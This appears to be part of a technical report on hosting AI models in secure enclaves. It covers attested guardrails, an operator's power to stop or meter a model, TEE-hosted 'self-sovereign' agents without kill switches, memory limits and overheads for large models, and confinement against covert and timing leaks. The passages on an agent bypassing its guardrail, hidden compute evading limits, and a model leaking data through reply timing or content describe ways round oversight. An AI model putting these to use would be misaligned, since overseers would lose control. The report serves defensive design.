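The system puts a public wrapper program and the guardrail into an enclave, and the hardware measures both. The developer then loads its private agent, which the hardware does not measure. The wrapper handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls. When the agent produces a response, the enclave signs a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the prompt and response. A user can check offline that the response came from an enclave with the promised guardrail.

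Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of guardrail code, altered bytes in the attestation, and modified responses after the agent had produced them. Verification detected the change in all 10 trials of the first attack and all 100 trials of each of the others. These tests show that the signatures and hashes detect such tampering, but not how well the guardrail itself resists a skilled attacker.

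The guardrails and the agent took 25 to 38% longer to run inside an enclave than without one. Producing an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. The machine cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave needs enough memory to hold its entire software environment. An insurer that already owns a large server would not face the same increase.

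The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to find toxic messages in a set of real conversations. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. A better classifier would improve these figures, but the attestation would look equally valid with a good or bad one.

A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and look for ways around it. Keeping the guardrail secret would make this harder, but then nobody could check what it did. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. They suggest that users ask for guardrails that the wider research community has tested and recommends.

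The private agent is also a danger because it shares the enclave with the guardrail and may be able to bypass the checks if it can run commands there. Jin and colleagues propose allowing developers to load only prompts and similar text that cannot run as code. Alternatively, a Wasm sandbox could put the wrapper and the agent in separate modules, much like the components in 2cVM, with the wrapper controlling every function the agent can call. This separation is an advantage of the two-way sandbox over an enclave alone, and it would hold for an opaque model as long as the runtime had no exploitable flaw.

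In the experiments, all the language models, including Llama Guard, ran on outside services that the enclave contacted over the internet. The attestation showed which service the wrapper called and how, but not what happened there. To rely on an attested monitor, the insurer would need the model and the classifier to run inside protected hardware too.

So the third premise is partly right. Attested rules can replace inspection for questions about the software, such as whether every prompt passes through a filter. But the insurer can't use them to predict how often the filter will be wrong, or what the model will do with the prompts that get through.

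### The machine next door

An attestation covers only the enclave that produced it. Gloria Z points out that a machine's operator could run a monitored model in one confidential virtual machine and an unmonitored one in another. An inspector who saw only the first virtual machine's attestation would not know that the second existed.

This matters when governments try to enforce limits on AI. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the operator hid 1% of them, those 100 GPUs could perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. They would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about four months.

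Inspectors could compare the declared work with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic, since training a model and running one produce different patterns. They could also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs. Gloria Z thinks these checks might catch many false declarations, but that setting a tight limit on hidden computing is an unsolved problem.

The insurer can know whether a second copy of the model is running on its own server, because it decides what starts there. A regulator that allowed the insurer to run the model only with a monitor would need some way to know that the insurer wasn't also running a copy without one. The developer can help by logging every release of the key to the weights, since each new enclave needs its own release.

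### What the operator still controls

Encryption prevents the insurer from reading the model's work, but the model still depends on the insurer's electricity, processors and network. Cohere acknowledges that in its own service, the infrastructure operator can stop or restart the protected environment and see the timing and size of requests and which model they go to.

| What the insurer controls | What it can do | What it cannot do |
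|---|---|---|
| Power | Stop the model at any time | Stop copies on other machines |
| Scheduling | Decide when the model runs and how much computing it gets | Slow harmful work without slowing useful work |
| Network | Block addresses, limit traffic or disconnect the model | Read encrypted messages |
| Metering | Record the number, size and timing of requests | See what the requests are about |
| Keys | Block the exchange that unlocks the weights, and withhold passwords to its own systems | Take back a key that the enclave already has |

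Some of these powers work best together. If the insurer stops the enclave and refuses to carry messages to the KMS, the model cannot start again on that server, provided the loader never saves the data key to disk. The insurer can check this in the source code. It can also release its own passwords only to an enclave with an approved measurement, the same way the developer protects the weights.

The insurer has finer control through the network than through the power switch. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave can communicate only through a defined connection to the host, so all its traffic passes through programs that the insurer runs. The insurer could allow connections only to the brokers and the KMS. It can enforce this rule outside the enclave, so the rule would work even if the developer's software didn't do what the developer claimed.

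Metering can reveal unusual activity. If a broker who normally sends 40 questions a day suddenly sends 10,000, the insurer has good reason to call, even if it can't read the questions. An instruction counter like AccTEE's would add an agreed record of how much work the model had done. But more precise metering also gives the brokers less privacy. Gloria Z notes that timing and traffic volume can identify users, and that researchers have used processors' performance counters to extract secrets from protected machines.

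All these controls except advance restrictions depend on the insurer noticing a problem. It might learn of one from an alert, unusual traffic or a victim's complaint, but by then the model may already have done the harm. An operator that can't read the traffic should therefore set tight limits before the model starts, and decide by then which signs will lead it to shut the model down.

### Agents whose makers hold no keys

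Some developers have deliberately given up more control than the insurer would. They run AI agents in TEEs and let the agents hold the keys to their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Supporters call these agents self-sovereign. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed eight people who had experience with such agents and analysed eight public talks about them. One developer said the team could not get into its agent's email or Twitter account.

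The main attraction was trust, because people may be more willing to send money to an agent whose maker can't take the money or secretly change the agent's instructions. But the TEE protects a badly behaved agent just as well. Interviewees described agents that accepted false information from strangers and published material that nobody could delete. Hu and colleagues found that these agents have no kill switch by default. One interviewee said it is very hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and will not start again elsewhere.

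Most of the agents were easier to stop than the word "self-sovereign" suggests. Several interviewees said an agent would fail if someone cut off its data feeds or outside services. One project automatically shut an agent down if its market value fell for two weeks. That rule depends on an agent's popularity with investors, so it would not stop a profitable agent from causing harm.

Hu and colleagues describe responsibility as diffuse, because it could fall on the original developer, the people who run the machines or the people who own the agent's tokens. One developer nonetheless felt legally responsible for an agent's actions, including those involving a cryptocurrency that someone else had launched, because the developer's team controlled whether the agent kept running. This was one person's view, not a court ruling, and the study was small and relied partly on referrals to find participants.

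The same reasoning would apply to the insurer, which can't read the model's work but can turn the model off. If the model harmed someone, the insurer could show that it had never seen the conversation, but it would still have to explain why it agreed to host the model and what it did to limit the damage.

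## Fitting large model weights inside an enclave

So far, this report has assumed as its fourth premise that the weights and computation of the insurer's model are inside both the Wasm sandbox and the SGX enclave. This can be true of a small model, but a large one runs into limits on memory and then on speed. The usual workarounds take the model out of the Wasm sandbox.

### How much memory a model needs

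The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the size of each. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB for its weights. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but can make the model's answers worse.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
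| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

An ordinary Wasm module has 32-bit addresses, which limit its linear memory to 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB). That can hold 2.1 billion parameters at 16 bits or 8.6 billion at 4 bits, if nothing else needs space. But a language model also stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) it has read or written, to avoid recomputing them. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023), these results take half a mebibyte per token at 16 bits. With the weights rounded to 4 bits, the module would have room for about 1,500 tokens. All the brokers using the model at once would share this space, which one client's medical history could fill.

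The amount of memory an enclave can use depends on the chip. Twine's test machine had 93 MiB of usable EPC, enough for about 49 million parameters at 16 bits. A larger model could run if the system swapped pages in and out. But most language models are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token, so the system would have to swap nearly the whole model each time. The largest server chips now offer 512 GiB (about 550 GB) per processor, enough for 275 billion parameters at 16 bits. A trillion parameters don't fit at 8 bits but do at 4, with 50 GB left for everything else. The insurer gets this much memory only on the chips with weaker protection against physical attacks.

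Some newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This saves time but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

### 64-bit Wasm memory

The Memory64 extension, now part of the Wasm 3.0 standard, removes the 4 GiB limit by giving modules 64-bit addresses, but it can make programs much slower. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), a post from the team behind SpiderMonkey, Firefox's Wasm engine, reports slowdowns of 10% to more than 100%, depending on the program.

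The slowdown comes from bounds checks. Outside an enclave, the hardware can do these checks for a 32-bit module because the runtime can reserve 4 GiB of addresses, enough to cover nearly every access the module could attempt. A 64-bit module can form any address the computer has, so no reserved region is large enough and the runtime has to check each access in software.

Moving to 64-bit addresses should slow a program in an SGX enclave less than it slows one in a browser, because 32-bit modules inside SGX already need software checks. This is inferred from how the checks work and would still have to be measured with a language model.

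The SpiderMonkey team mentions a 16 GB limit on 64-bit Wasm memories. The limit is part of Wasm's JavaScript interface, so it doesn't apply to a standalone runtime such as WAMR. It would probably apply to a design like AccTEE, which runs Wasm in a browser's JavaScript engine.

According to WAMR's build guide, *Build iwasm*, the runtime supports Memory64 only if the developer enables it at build time, and only with AOT compilation or the classic interpreter. The classic interpreter runs at about half the speed of WAMR's faster interpreter and lacks vector (SIMD) instructions. A developer could also try to split the weights among several 4 GiB memories, but WAMR supports multiple memories only in the classic interpreter.

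This leaves AOT as the only practical way to run a large model as Wasm in WAMR. Just-in-time compilation would have let the developer hide its bytecode, but it doesn't support Memory64, so the developer and the insurer would probably have to agree on a hash of the compiled code instead. That step is important for the insurer because WAMR by default assumes that AOT files are valid and unforged. WAMR has an optional validator, but it is off by default.

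Other runtimes support Memory64 better but suit the insurer's machine less well. WasmEdge's *Upgrade to 0.17.0* describes Memory64 as enabled by default in the interpreter and compilers. Wasmtime's *Wasm Proposals* lists it as fully supported for ordinary modules, but unfinished and off by default for the Component Model. A large model would therefore be hard to fit in one of 2cVM's components today.

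### What Wasm code cannot use

Intel's recent server processors have a matrix unit called AMX, which multiplies blocks of numbers in a single operation. Language models consist mostly of such multiplications, and AMX can make them two to six times faster. Wasm has no instruction for AMX, because Wasm programs have to run on any processor.

Wasm's vector instructions also handle only 128 bits at a time, or eight 16-bit numbers, while the widest on Intel's servers handle 512. The flexible vectors proposal would let Wasm use longer vectors, but Wasmtime lists it as unimplemented. Wasm's ban on aggressive floating-point optimisations made 2cVM's digit recogniser slower. The relaxed SIMD extension, which Wasmtime now fully supports, loosens that ban a little by letting some vector instructions give slightly different results on different processors.

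How much this matters depends on what the model is doing. To produce one token for one broker, a dense model reads all its weights once and does little arithmetic with each, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. If the insurer's processor can read 300 GB per second, a 140 GB model needs at least 0.47 seconds per token. If software bounds checks cut the bandwidth to 64% of that, as they did in the STREAM benchmark, it needs about 0.73 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up only 4 GB, so even with the checks it could in principle produce about 48 tokens per second.

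Reading a long prompt or serving many brokers at once takes far more arithmetic for each weight the processor fetches. In both cases, the lack of AMX would slow a Wasm model badly. Fast inference also needs many processor cores, and WAMR offers threads only as a build option.

A Wasm program can't control a GPU directly at all. It has to call a function that somebody else has written in native code.

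### WASI-NN

The standard function set for this purpose is WASI-NN, a proposed part of WASI for neural networks. The module calls WASI-NN to run inference, and a native library such as OpenVINO or llama.cpp performs the computation. The Bytecode Alliance's *Machine Learning in WebAssembly* describes the sequence of calls, which would go roughly as follows for one of the insurer's brokers.

1. The module calls `load` and passes the model as one or more blocks of bytes, which the interface doesn't interpret. The library reads the bytes and builds the model in its own memory.
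2. The module asks for an execution context, the library's working state for one computation. It then uses `set_input` to pass the broker's question as a table of numbers.
3. The module calls `compute`, and the library does all the arithmetic in native code. It can use AMX, wide vectors or a GPU if it supports them.
4. The module copies the result back into its linear memory and picks the next token. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the answer is complete.

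After the first step, the module no longer needs the weights. It may never hold them at all, because a runtime can load models itself before the module starts. In Wasmtime, the `preload` function does this from a list of folders. Preloading also lets a module with 4 GiB of memory use a 140 GB model.

But the model is then outside the Wasm sandbox. Its weights are in the library's memory, and the processor runs the library's machine code without Wasm's address checks. The library becomes part of the TCB for both sides of the two-way sandbox, and it is many times larger than Twine's 50 KiB runtime. Like the public loader, the library must read the developer's files, but Wasm would no longer contain an attack that exploited a bug in its file-reading code.

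This risk is still smaller than that of hosting the developer's own native program, because the insurer can choose an open-source library, compile it and have the compiled library's hash included in the measurement. The wasi-nn proposal leaves the choice of library to whoever runs the module, and WAMR can be built with llama.cpp, ONNX, OpenVINO or TensorFlow Lite. A developer with an unusual secret architecture may find that none of these libraries can run its model.

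The library's location matters to the developer too. If the library runs inside the enclave, the insurer can't read the weights, but someone has to adapt the library to run there first. If the runtime instead passes the calls to a library outside the enclave, for example to reach an ordinary GPU, the insurer can read the weights and the brokers' questions.

### Native models in SGX and TDX

Researchers have run full-size language models in enclaves without Wasm. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two servers, each with two fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors. All the tests ran native code, using PyTorch with an Intel extension that uses AMX. The SGX tests also used Gramine, a library operating system. The results therefore measure the overhead of the hardware protection but not that of a Wasm layer.

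On a single processor, SGX slowed the model by 4.80 to 6.15% compared with the same machine without protection, and TDX slowed it by 5.51 to 10.68%. Part of the TDX slowdown comes from running in a virtual machine, which slowed the model by 1.82 to 5.38% even without TDX. Every single-processor setup took less than 200 milliseconds to produce a token, which is the time an average person takes to read a word.

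The 70-billion-parameter model needed two processors on these machines. TDX's overhead rose to between 12.11% and 23.81%, and the model no longer generated text as fast as a person reads. The processors have to encrypt everything they send each other, and TDX did not apply instructions about which processor's memory to use. SGX's overhead reached 230%. SGX presents the memory of both processors as a single pool, so all of a program's data can end up in one processor's memory, and the other processor has to fetch it from there. Chrapek and colleagues left these SGX results out of their graphs and published speeds for the 70-billion model only under TDX.

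For the insurer, the useful limit for SGX is therefore the EPC attached to one processor. A server with two processors may offer 1 TiB in total, enough on paper for a trillion parameters at 8 bits, but each processor has at most 512 GiB. That might be enough for 70 billion parameters, while a chip with a 64 GB EPC could hold them only at 4 bits.

Running on processors can also be cheap for small jobs. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model at Google's cloud prices. A confidential GPU cost up to 100% more than a TDX processor when it handled few requests at a time, and the two cost the same at 128 requests. With longer prompts, the GPU became competitive at fewer simultaneous requests. At four requests, doubling the prompt length turned the processor's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage. The insurer would probably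 be better off with the GPU, because the medical histories its brokers send make for long prompts.

### One confidential GPU

Three studies measured small and medium models on a single H100, the first NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing. Chrapek and colleagues rented one to put their processor results in context. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) simulated a service receiving a steady stream of requests. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a complete open-source system for private inference and compares it to the same system without any hardware protection.

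| Study | Model | Delay before the first token | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Not given | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Mistral, 7 billion | 21.8% longer | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Qwen3, 30 billion | 27.8% longer | 17.5% |
| *OpenPcc* | Llama 3, 8 billion | 6.73% longer (median) | 3.78% (median) |

Wang, Waqas and Smith report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides by the normal speed, as the other studies do. They found that the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in normal mode. They advise operators to set aside 15 to 25% extra capacity.

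All three studies used the H100, so the gap between 4% and 17% must come from the software, the workload or the rest of the machine. Wang, Waqas and Smith didn't trace where the time went.

OpenPcc's design resembles Pattern Labs and Anthropic's, but anyone can rebuild OpenPcc from its source code. The model runs in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 attached, and an Intel service combines the evidence from the processor and the GPU into a signed token for the broker's software to check. The virtual machine has no login and erases the question and the intermediate results before it sends the reply.

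Each attestation takes about two seconds, but many requests can share one. If an attestation is valid for five minutes and covers more than 200 requests, it adds an average of less than 11 milliseconds per request. Very short jobs slow down the most. For a single 32-token prompt, the first token took 28.9% longer.

One of OpenPcc's settings looks too lenient for the insurer's case. It lets the broker's software accept a processor that Intel rates as out of date, which may lack security fixes. The brokers could write a stricter policy, but they would then lose the service whenever the insurer was slow to update.

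OpenPcc protects users against whoever runs the service and the cloud beneath it. It doesn't try to protect either of them from the model.

### Newer GPUs and larger models

An H100 has 80 or 94 GB of memory, too little for 70 billion parameters at 16 bits. Splitting a model across several H100s is awkward in confidential mode because the direct links between them aren't encrypted, so data has to go through the CPU. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links. Eight Blackwell B200 chips have about 1,460 GB of usable memory in total, enough for a trillion parameters at 8 bits.

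Two studies measured the performance of Blackwell chips under TDX. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a B300 lost 13 to 27% of its throughput on most serving workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3% on B200s, but only with tuned software. With standard software, a small model on one B200 lost 34 to 39%.

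Both teams found that the GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode as it does normally. The slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Neither can read the other's protected memory, so everything they exchange must pass through a shared area in encrypted form. Yin and Wang measured a drop in transfer speed from 55 to 11 GB per second for a single program. Inference software makes this worse because it sends many small pieces of data and relies on overlapping transfers, which have to run one at a time in confidential mode.

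Asad and Grunseid found a similar delay in the commands that start each calculation, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A standard inference program sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, so the expected delay was 2.2 milliseconds per round, and they measured 2.28. In a simplified test, recording a whole round in advance and sending it as one command removed nearly all of the delay.

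Some of these fixes are easy. Yin and Wang turned off a scheduling option that normally speeds up a common inference program, and the loss on one workload fell from 21% to 9%. They also cut the time to load a 59 GiB model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. The insurer would benefit from faster loading whenever it restarted the service to install a patched version.

For larger models, the main additional cost is encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's results show how much it varies.

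| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1 | Patched software | 1.2% (median) |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 | Long answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | Long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | Short answers | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 8 | Prompts of about 4,000 tokens | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 8 | Prompts of about 32,000 tokens | 1.9% |

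Spreading a model over more chips than it needs increases the performance loss, because the chips have to exchange more encrypted data. The MiniMax model ran almost as fast on four GPUs as on eight. An insurer whose brokers want one-line answers should expect a loss closer to 14% than to 1.5%.

Employees of confidential computing companies wrote both papers, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Still, the two teams independently blame the link to the processor, and the H100 results fit this explanation. A loss of a few per cent seems realistic for a well-tuned service, but an insurer that installs standard software may lose a third of its capacity.

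When a model runs on several GPUs, a program on the operator's side, called Fabric Manager, sets up the switches that connect them. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can't yet attest this program or the routes it has chosen. Encryption should keep the insurer from reading data that it misroutes, but the developer still has to rely on the insurer for part of the system that connects the GPUs.

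The sources also contradict each other about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100's memory is unencrypted, but OpenPcc's description assumes it is encrypted. For Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid describe encrypted memory, while Yin and Wang describe memory that the chip prevents outsiders from accessing but does not encrypt. The developer should get a clear answer from NVIDIA. In data-centre GPUs the memory is in the same package as the processor, so the interposers used against ordinary memory modules wouldn't fit there.

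### Three layouts

These limits leave the insurer with three realistic layouts, and in only one of them is the model inside both layers.

| | Everything in Wasm inside SGX | Native inference in a TEE, tools in Wasm | Inference on a confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | The module's linear memory | Protected memory outside the Wasm sandbox | The GPU's protected memory |
| Does hardware hide the model from the insurer? | Yes, SGX | Yes, SGX or a confidential virtual machine | Yes, a confidential virtual machine and the GPU |
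| Does Wasm protect the insurer from the model's program? | Yes | No, only from code that runs as a tool | No, only from any tools or control program in Wasm |
| What else holds the program in | Limits on the surrounding process | The same limits with SGX, or the hypervisor with a virtual machine | The hypervisor |
| Model size | Up to about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, or more with Memory64 | Tested up to 70 billion | Tested up to 397 billion |

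Putting everything in Wasm inside SGX satisfies the fourth premise. It suits a model that sorts claims into categories, or a safety classifier that checks a larger model's output. With Memory64 and AOT compilation, a larger model could also fit. A mixture-of-experts model might be the best candidate, because it needs a lot of memory but reads only a small part of it for each token. The insurer would have to run its own speed tests, because the models that AccTEE, WAVEN and 2cVM ran as Wasm in protected memory were far smaller than a modern language model.

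Native inference still protects the model from the insurer, but it removes Wasm's protection of the insurer from the inference program. SGX is slightly faster than a confidential virtual machine, but it is a poor choice for native inference because it doesn't keep native code out of the surrounding process, whereas the hypervisor still confines a confidential virtual machine. Wasm is still useful for tools, such as a calculator or an environment for running model-written code. An arrangement that uses WASI-NN also counts as native inference, even though the program that calls the library is a Wasm module.

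A confidential GPU is the only layout with published results for models of several hundred billion parameters. To use one, the insurer gives up both SGX and the Wasm sandbox around the model, and relies on its hypervisor to confine the virtual machine. This is a reasonable substitute, because cloud companies already use hypervisors to separate customers who don't trust each other. But a hypervisor controls access to whole devices and network connections, while a Wasm runtime can check each function call.

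A supplier could describe any of these layouts as a model running with a Wasm sandbox in protected hardware. The insurer can tell them apart by looking at the module's imports, the outside functions that every Wasm module has to declare. If these include WASI-NN or another function that returns a model's answers, the inference happens outside the module. Even if the developer keeps the module secret, the insurer can choose a runtime that doesn't supply such functions, and a module that needs them won't start.

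## Isolation, confinement and leakage through permitted channels

A runtime that supplies only a few functions limits where a model's output can go, but not what the output contains. The fifth premise is that rules on the interface limit what the model can reveal and cause. Researchers already faced the question of what ordinary programs can reveal in the 1970s.

### Lampson's confinement problem

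Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service that somebody else wrote. It might do its job badly or leak the data to the service's owner. Unlike bad work, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. A program is confined if it can't pass the data to anyone but the customer.

Isolation is weaker than confinement, because an isolated module can still leak data. Suppose a Wasm module reads a client's medical history and tells the broker whether a claim is covered. It can't access files, the network or memory outside its own. But its author made it finish in one second if the client has diabetes and in two seconds otherwise. The insurer can't read the enclave, but it can learn whether the client has diabetes by timing the module.

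Lampson sorted leaks into three classes:

- **Storage channels** are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Even the fact that a file is in use can serve as storage.
- **Legitimate channels** carry information as part of the service's job. Lampson's example is the bill, which the service's owner has to see and which could hide a few bits.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. A program that keeps the machine busy slows down other programs, and one of them can notice. Later researchers often use the term for hidden uses of storage too.

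Lampson also proposed rules for closing these channels. A confined program must not retain information between calls, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined. The caller must also determine everything that the program puts into legitimate and covert channels, a rule Lampson called masking. For a bill, the caller can calculate the amount from a published price list. For running time, masking may mean slowing the program to match a set schedule. If the slowdown is too great, the caller can accept some leakage and limit how much information the channel can carry.

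Masking can't work for a language model's replies. A broker who could specify the reply in advance wouldn't need the model.

Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 response by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead but that closing covert channels would slow systems down unreasonably. For a language model, the legitimate channel is harder to close than the covert ones. The insurer can delay or pad an encrypted reply with some overhead, but no rule can predetermine the reply's content without making the model useless.

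### Ryoan's rules

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) is the closest attempt at confinement inside SGX. It is designed to protect a user's data from both the company that wrote a program and the company that runs the machine, even if the two work together. The brokers would need this protection if the developer's module might be signalling to the insurer.

Ryoan runs each untrusted module in a Native Client sandbox inside an enclave. The module can load files and initialize before any private data arrives. Once it receives a user's data, it can't make system calls, and Ryoan supplies files and memory from inside the enclave instead. The module processes the data, produces output, and returns to the state it was in before the data arrived.

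| Rule | What it closes |
|---|---|
| No system calls after the data arrives | Signals in the number, order or details of requests to the operating system |
| All files stay in enclave memory | Signals in which files the module reads, and when |
| Output size depends only on input size | Signals in the length of the output |
| Reset after each input | One user's data turning up in another user's output |
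| One pass over each input | Small leaks about the same data adding up |

Ryoan enforces the output rule by padding short outputs and cutting off long ones. For the last rule, the user arranges the modules in a graph without loops, so data can't return to a module that has already processed it.

The Ryoan prototype limits leaks through timing but does not eliminate them. Hunt and colleagues describe how to close this channel by making every job take a fixed time, but they left that to future work. A module receives each input only once, so it can signal through its finishing time only once per request. With eight set finishing times, it can reveal at most three bits. Access to random numbers makes the problem worse, since a malicious module could then reveal something different each time a user submitted the same data. Ryoan therefore lets the user decide whether a module gets random numbers.

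Hunt and colleagues also exclude leaks through hardware, such as the processor's cache and page access patterns. They say these leaks must be fixed separately and that any one of them would defeat Ryoan's goals.

Ryoan also labels data with the parties whose secrets it may contain. In one example, the genetics company 23andMe sends features derived from a customer's health data to a classifier from Amazon. The result goes to a second 23andMe module, which checks that it doesn't reveal the company's methods before removing the company's label. The insurer could likewise supply a filter module that must approve any reply drawing on its own files, though the filter would have to recognise leaks in fluent text. The filter would read the brokers' questions, but Ryoan would confine it too, so it couldn't pass them on to the insurer.

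### What Ryoan costs

Hunt and colleagues tested Ryoan on a laptop with an early SGX processor. The design needed SGX features that weren't yet available, so they estimated part of the overhead.

| Task | Input | Extra running time over native code |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| Email filtering | 250 emails | 48% |
| Translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |
| Health analysis | 20,000 records | 419% |

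The health analysis slowed down most because each record took only about a millisecond to process, so most of the time went to the fixed work of handling a request. Images took about two seconds each, and the overhead was much smaller. A chat reply also takes seconds, so a language model's overhead would probably be closer to that of the image task. Ménétrey and colleagues' figure of 100% for Ryoan on genetic data covers only the sandbox and encryption.

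Resetting a module is much faster than restarting it. The virus scanner in the email test took 24 seconds to load its database and about an eighth of a second to check an email. Ryoan saves a copy of the module's memory after loading and restores only the pages that have changed. This took less than 10 milliseconds per input. A language model's weights don't change during inference, so a reset could leave them in place and erase only the intermediate results.

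### Deflection's checks

Ryoan confines a program from outside, whereas Deflection checks the program's machine code before running it. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed Deflection for data owners who aren't allowed to read the program that will process their data (*Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*). Its approach comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain rules.

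Formal proofs can be larger than the program itself, so Deflection's verifier only confirms that the developer's compiler has inserted the required safety checks. The verifier is small and public, and the data owner can check it through attestation without seeing the program.

The checks prevent the program from writing to memory outside the enclave, which SGX alone allows, and from changing its own code or jumping past a check. Everything the program sends over the network is encrypted and padded to a fixed length. Deflection can also limit how much of a result reaches the program's owner, for example to eight bits. The checks also stop the program if the processor interrupts it too often, since frequent interruptions may mean that the operating system is spying on it through a side channel.

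Deflection slowed programs by about 20% on average with all its policies, and by about 10% without the interruption policy. Ménétrey and colleagues give its maximum overhead as 32%, but Liu and colleagues report up to 39.8% in a suite of ten small benchmarks with all the policies. Without the interruption policy, the highest overhead in that suite was 25.0%. A neural-network benchmark ran 23.1% slower with all the policies.

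Liu and colleagues acknowledge that covert channels remain, including some in the processor's cache, and suggest that a policy on processing time could be added. Deflection would appeal to the insurer mainly because the developer could keep its inference program secret and still show that the program obeys the rules. But those rules govern where the bytes go and how many there are. An eight-bit output can carry one of 256 credit ratings but is far too small for a paragraph of advice.

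### The rules applied to a conversation

A model that sorts claims into 16 categories would fit Ryoan's rules well, much better than a conversational model would. The classifier always produces output of the same size, doesn't need to retain anything from the previous claim, and has a running time that hardly varies if all inputs are padded to the same length.

The rule on output size adds the least overhead. The enclave could pad every reply to the maximum length, and text is small enough that the extra traffic would hardly matter. But the brokers would have to wait for the whole reply instead of watching it appear word by word.

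A fixed running time would delay short replies. Suppose the model produces 20 tokens per second and a reply can have up to 1,000 tokens. Every reply would then take 50 seconds, even if it had only 100 tokens and was ready after five. With eight evenly spaced release times, the 100-token reply could go out after 6.25 seconds, but the choice of release time could leak up to three bits per reply.

A model needs the earlier turns to continue a conversation, but the ban on memory stops the enclave from keeping them. One solution is for the broker's software to resend the whole conversation with every question, so that the enclave can erase everything after each reply. Over 20 turns of 300 tokens each, the model would reread 57,000 tokens in a conversation of only 6,000. Resending also weakens the rule that a module processes each input only once. The first question goes through the model 20 times,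 and if each reply can be released at one of eight times, up to 60 bits about that question could leak, when 10 are enough to pick one diagnosis from a list of 1,000.

Another solution is to treat the whole conversation as one job and reset the model at the end. This avoids the rereading but still allows the repeated leaks. Hunt and colleagues similarly let a module handle several inputs before a reset, but warn that an email filter could use this to leak a password gradually. The compromise seems reasonable for a conversation between one broker and the model about one client. It wouldn't help with the agents that Forough and colleagues describe, which keep records of past sessions and consult them later.

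Commercial services often break the memory rule for speed. They save the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, explains that the second prompt then gets a faster response. A user who measures response times may be able to work out how another user's prompt begins. The insurer's enclave should therefore never share saved results between brokers, even if this makes the service slower.

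Who can enforce a timing rule depends on whom it protects. If the insurer worries that the model is leaking information to someone outside through the timing of its replies, it can hold the encrypted replies on its own server and release them on a schedule, without reading them. The brokers can't rely on this if the insurer is the one timing the replies. To protect them, the enclave has to delay the replies itself, and Hunt and colleagues describe controlling that delay without the operating system's cooperation as a challenge.

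### How much one reply can carry

Padding and delays don't limit what the model writes. But the length of a reply and the size of the model's vocabulary do set an upper bound on the information in it. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the reply has n, there are V<sup>n</sup> possible replies. Picking one of them conveys at most

n × log<sub>2</sub> V bits.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits. A reply of 500 tokens can therefore carry up to about 8,500 bits, or just over 1,000 bytes.

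The formula gives only an upper limit on what the tokens can convey, and it leaves out any information in the timing. Most sequences of tokens are nonsense, so a reply that has to read as a sensible answer to a broker's question can convey far less. The formula also doesn't show how much a particular model leaks, which might be nothing.

Large secrets would take a long time to leak under this bound. Even at the ceiling, copying out the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 132 million replies of this length, or about 90 years if 100 brokers each asked 40 questions a day. The developer would still have to worry about brokers using the replies to train an imitation, which doesn't require copying the weights.

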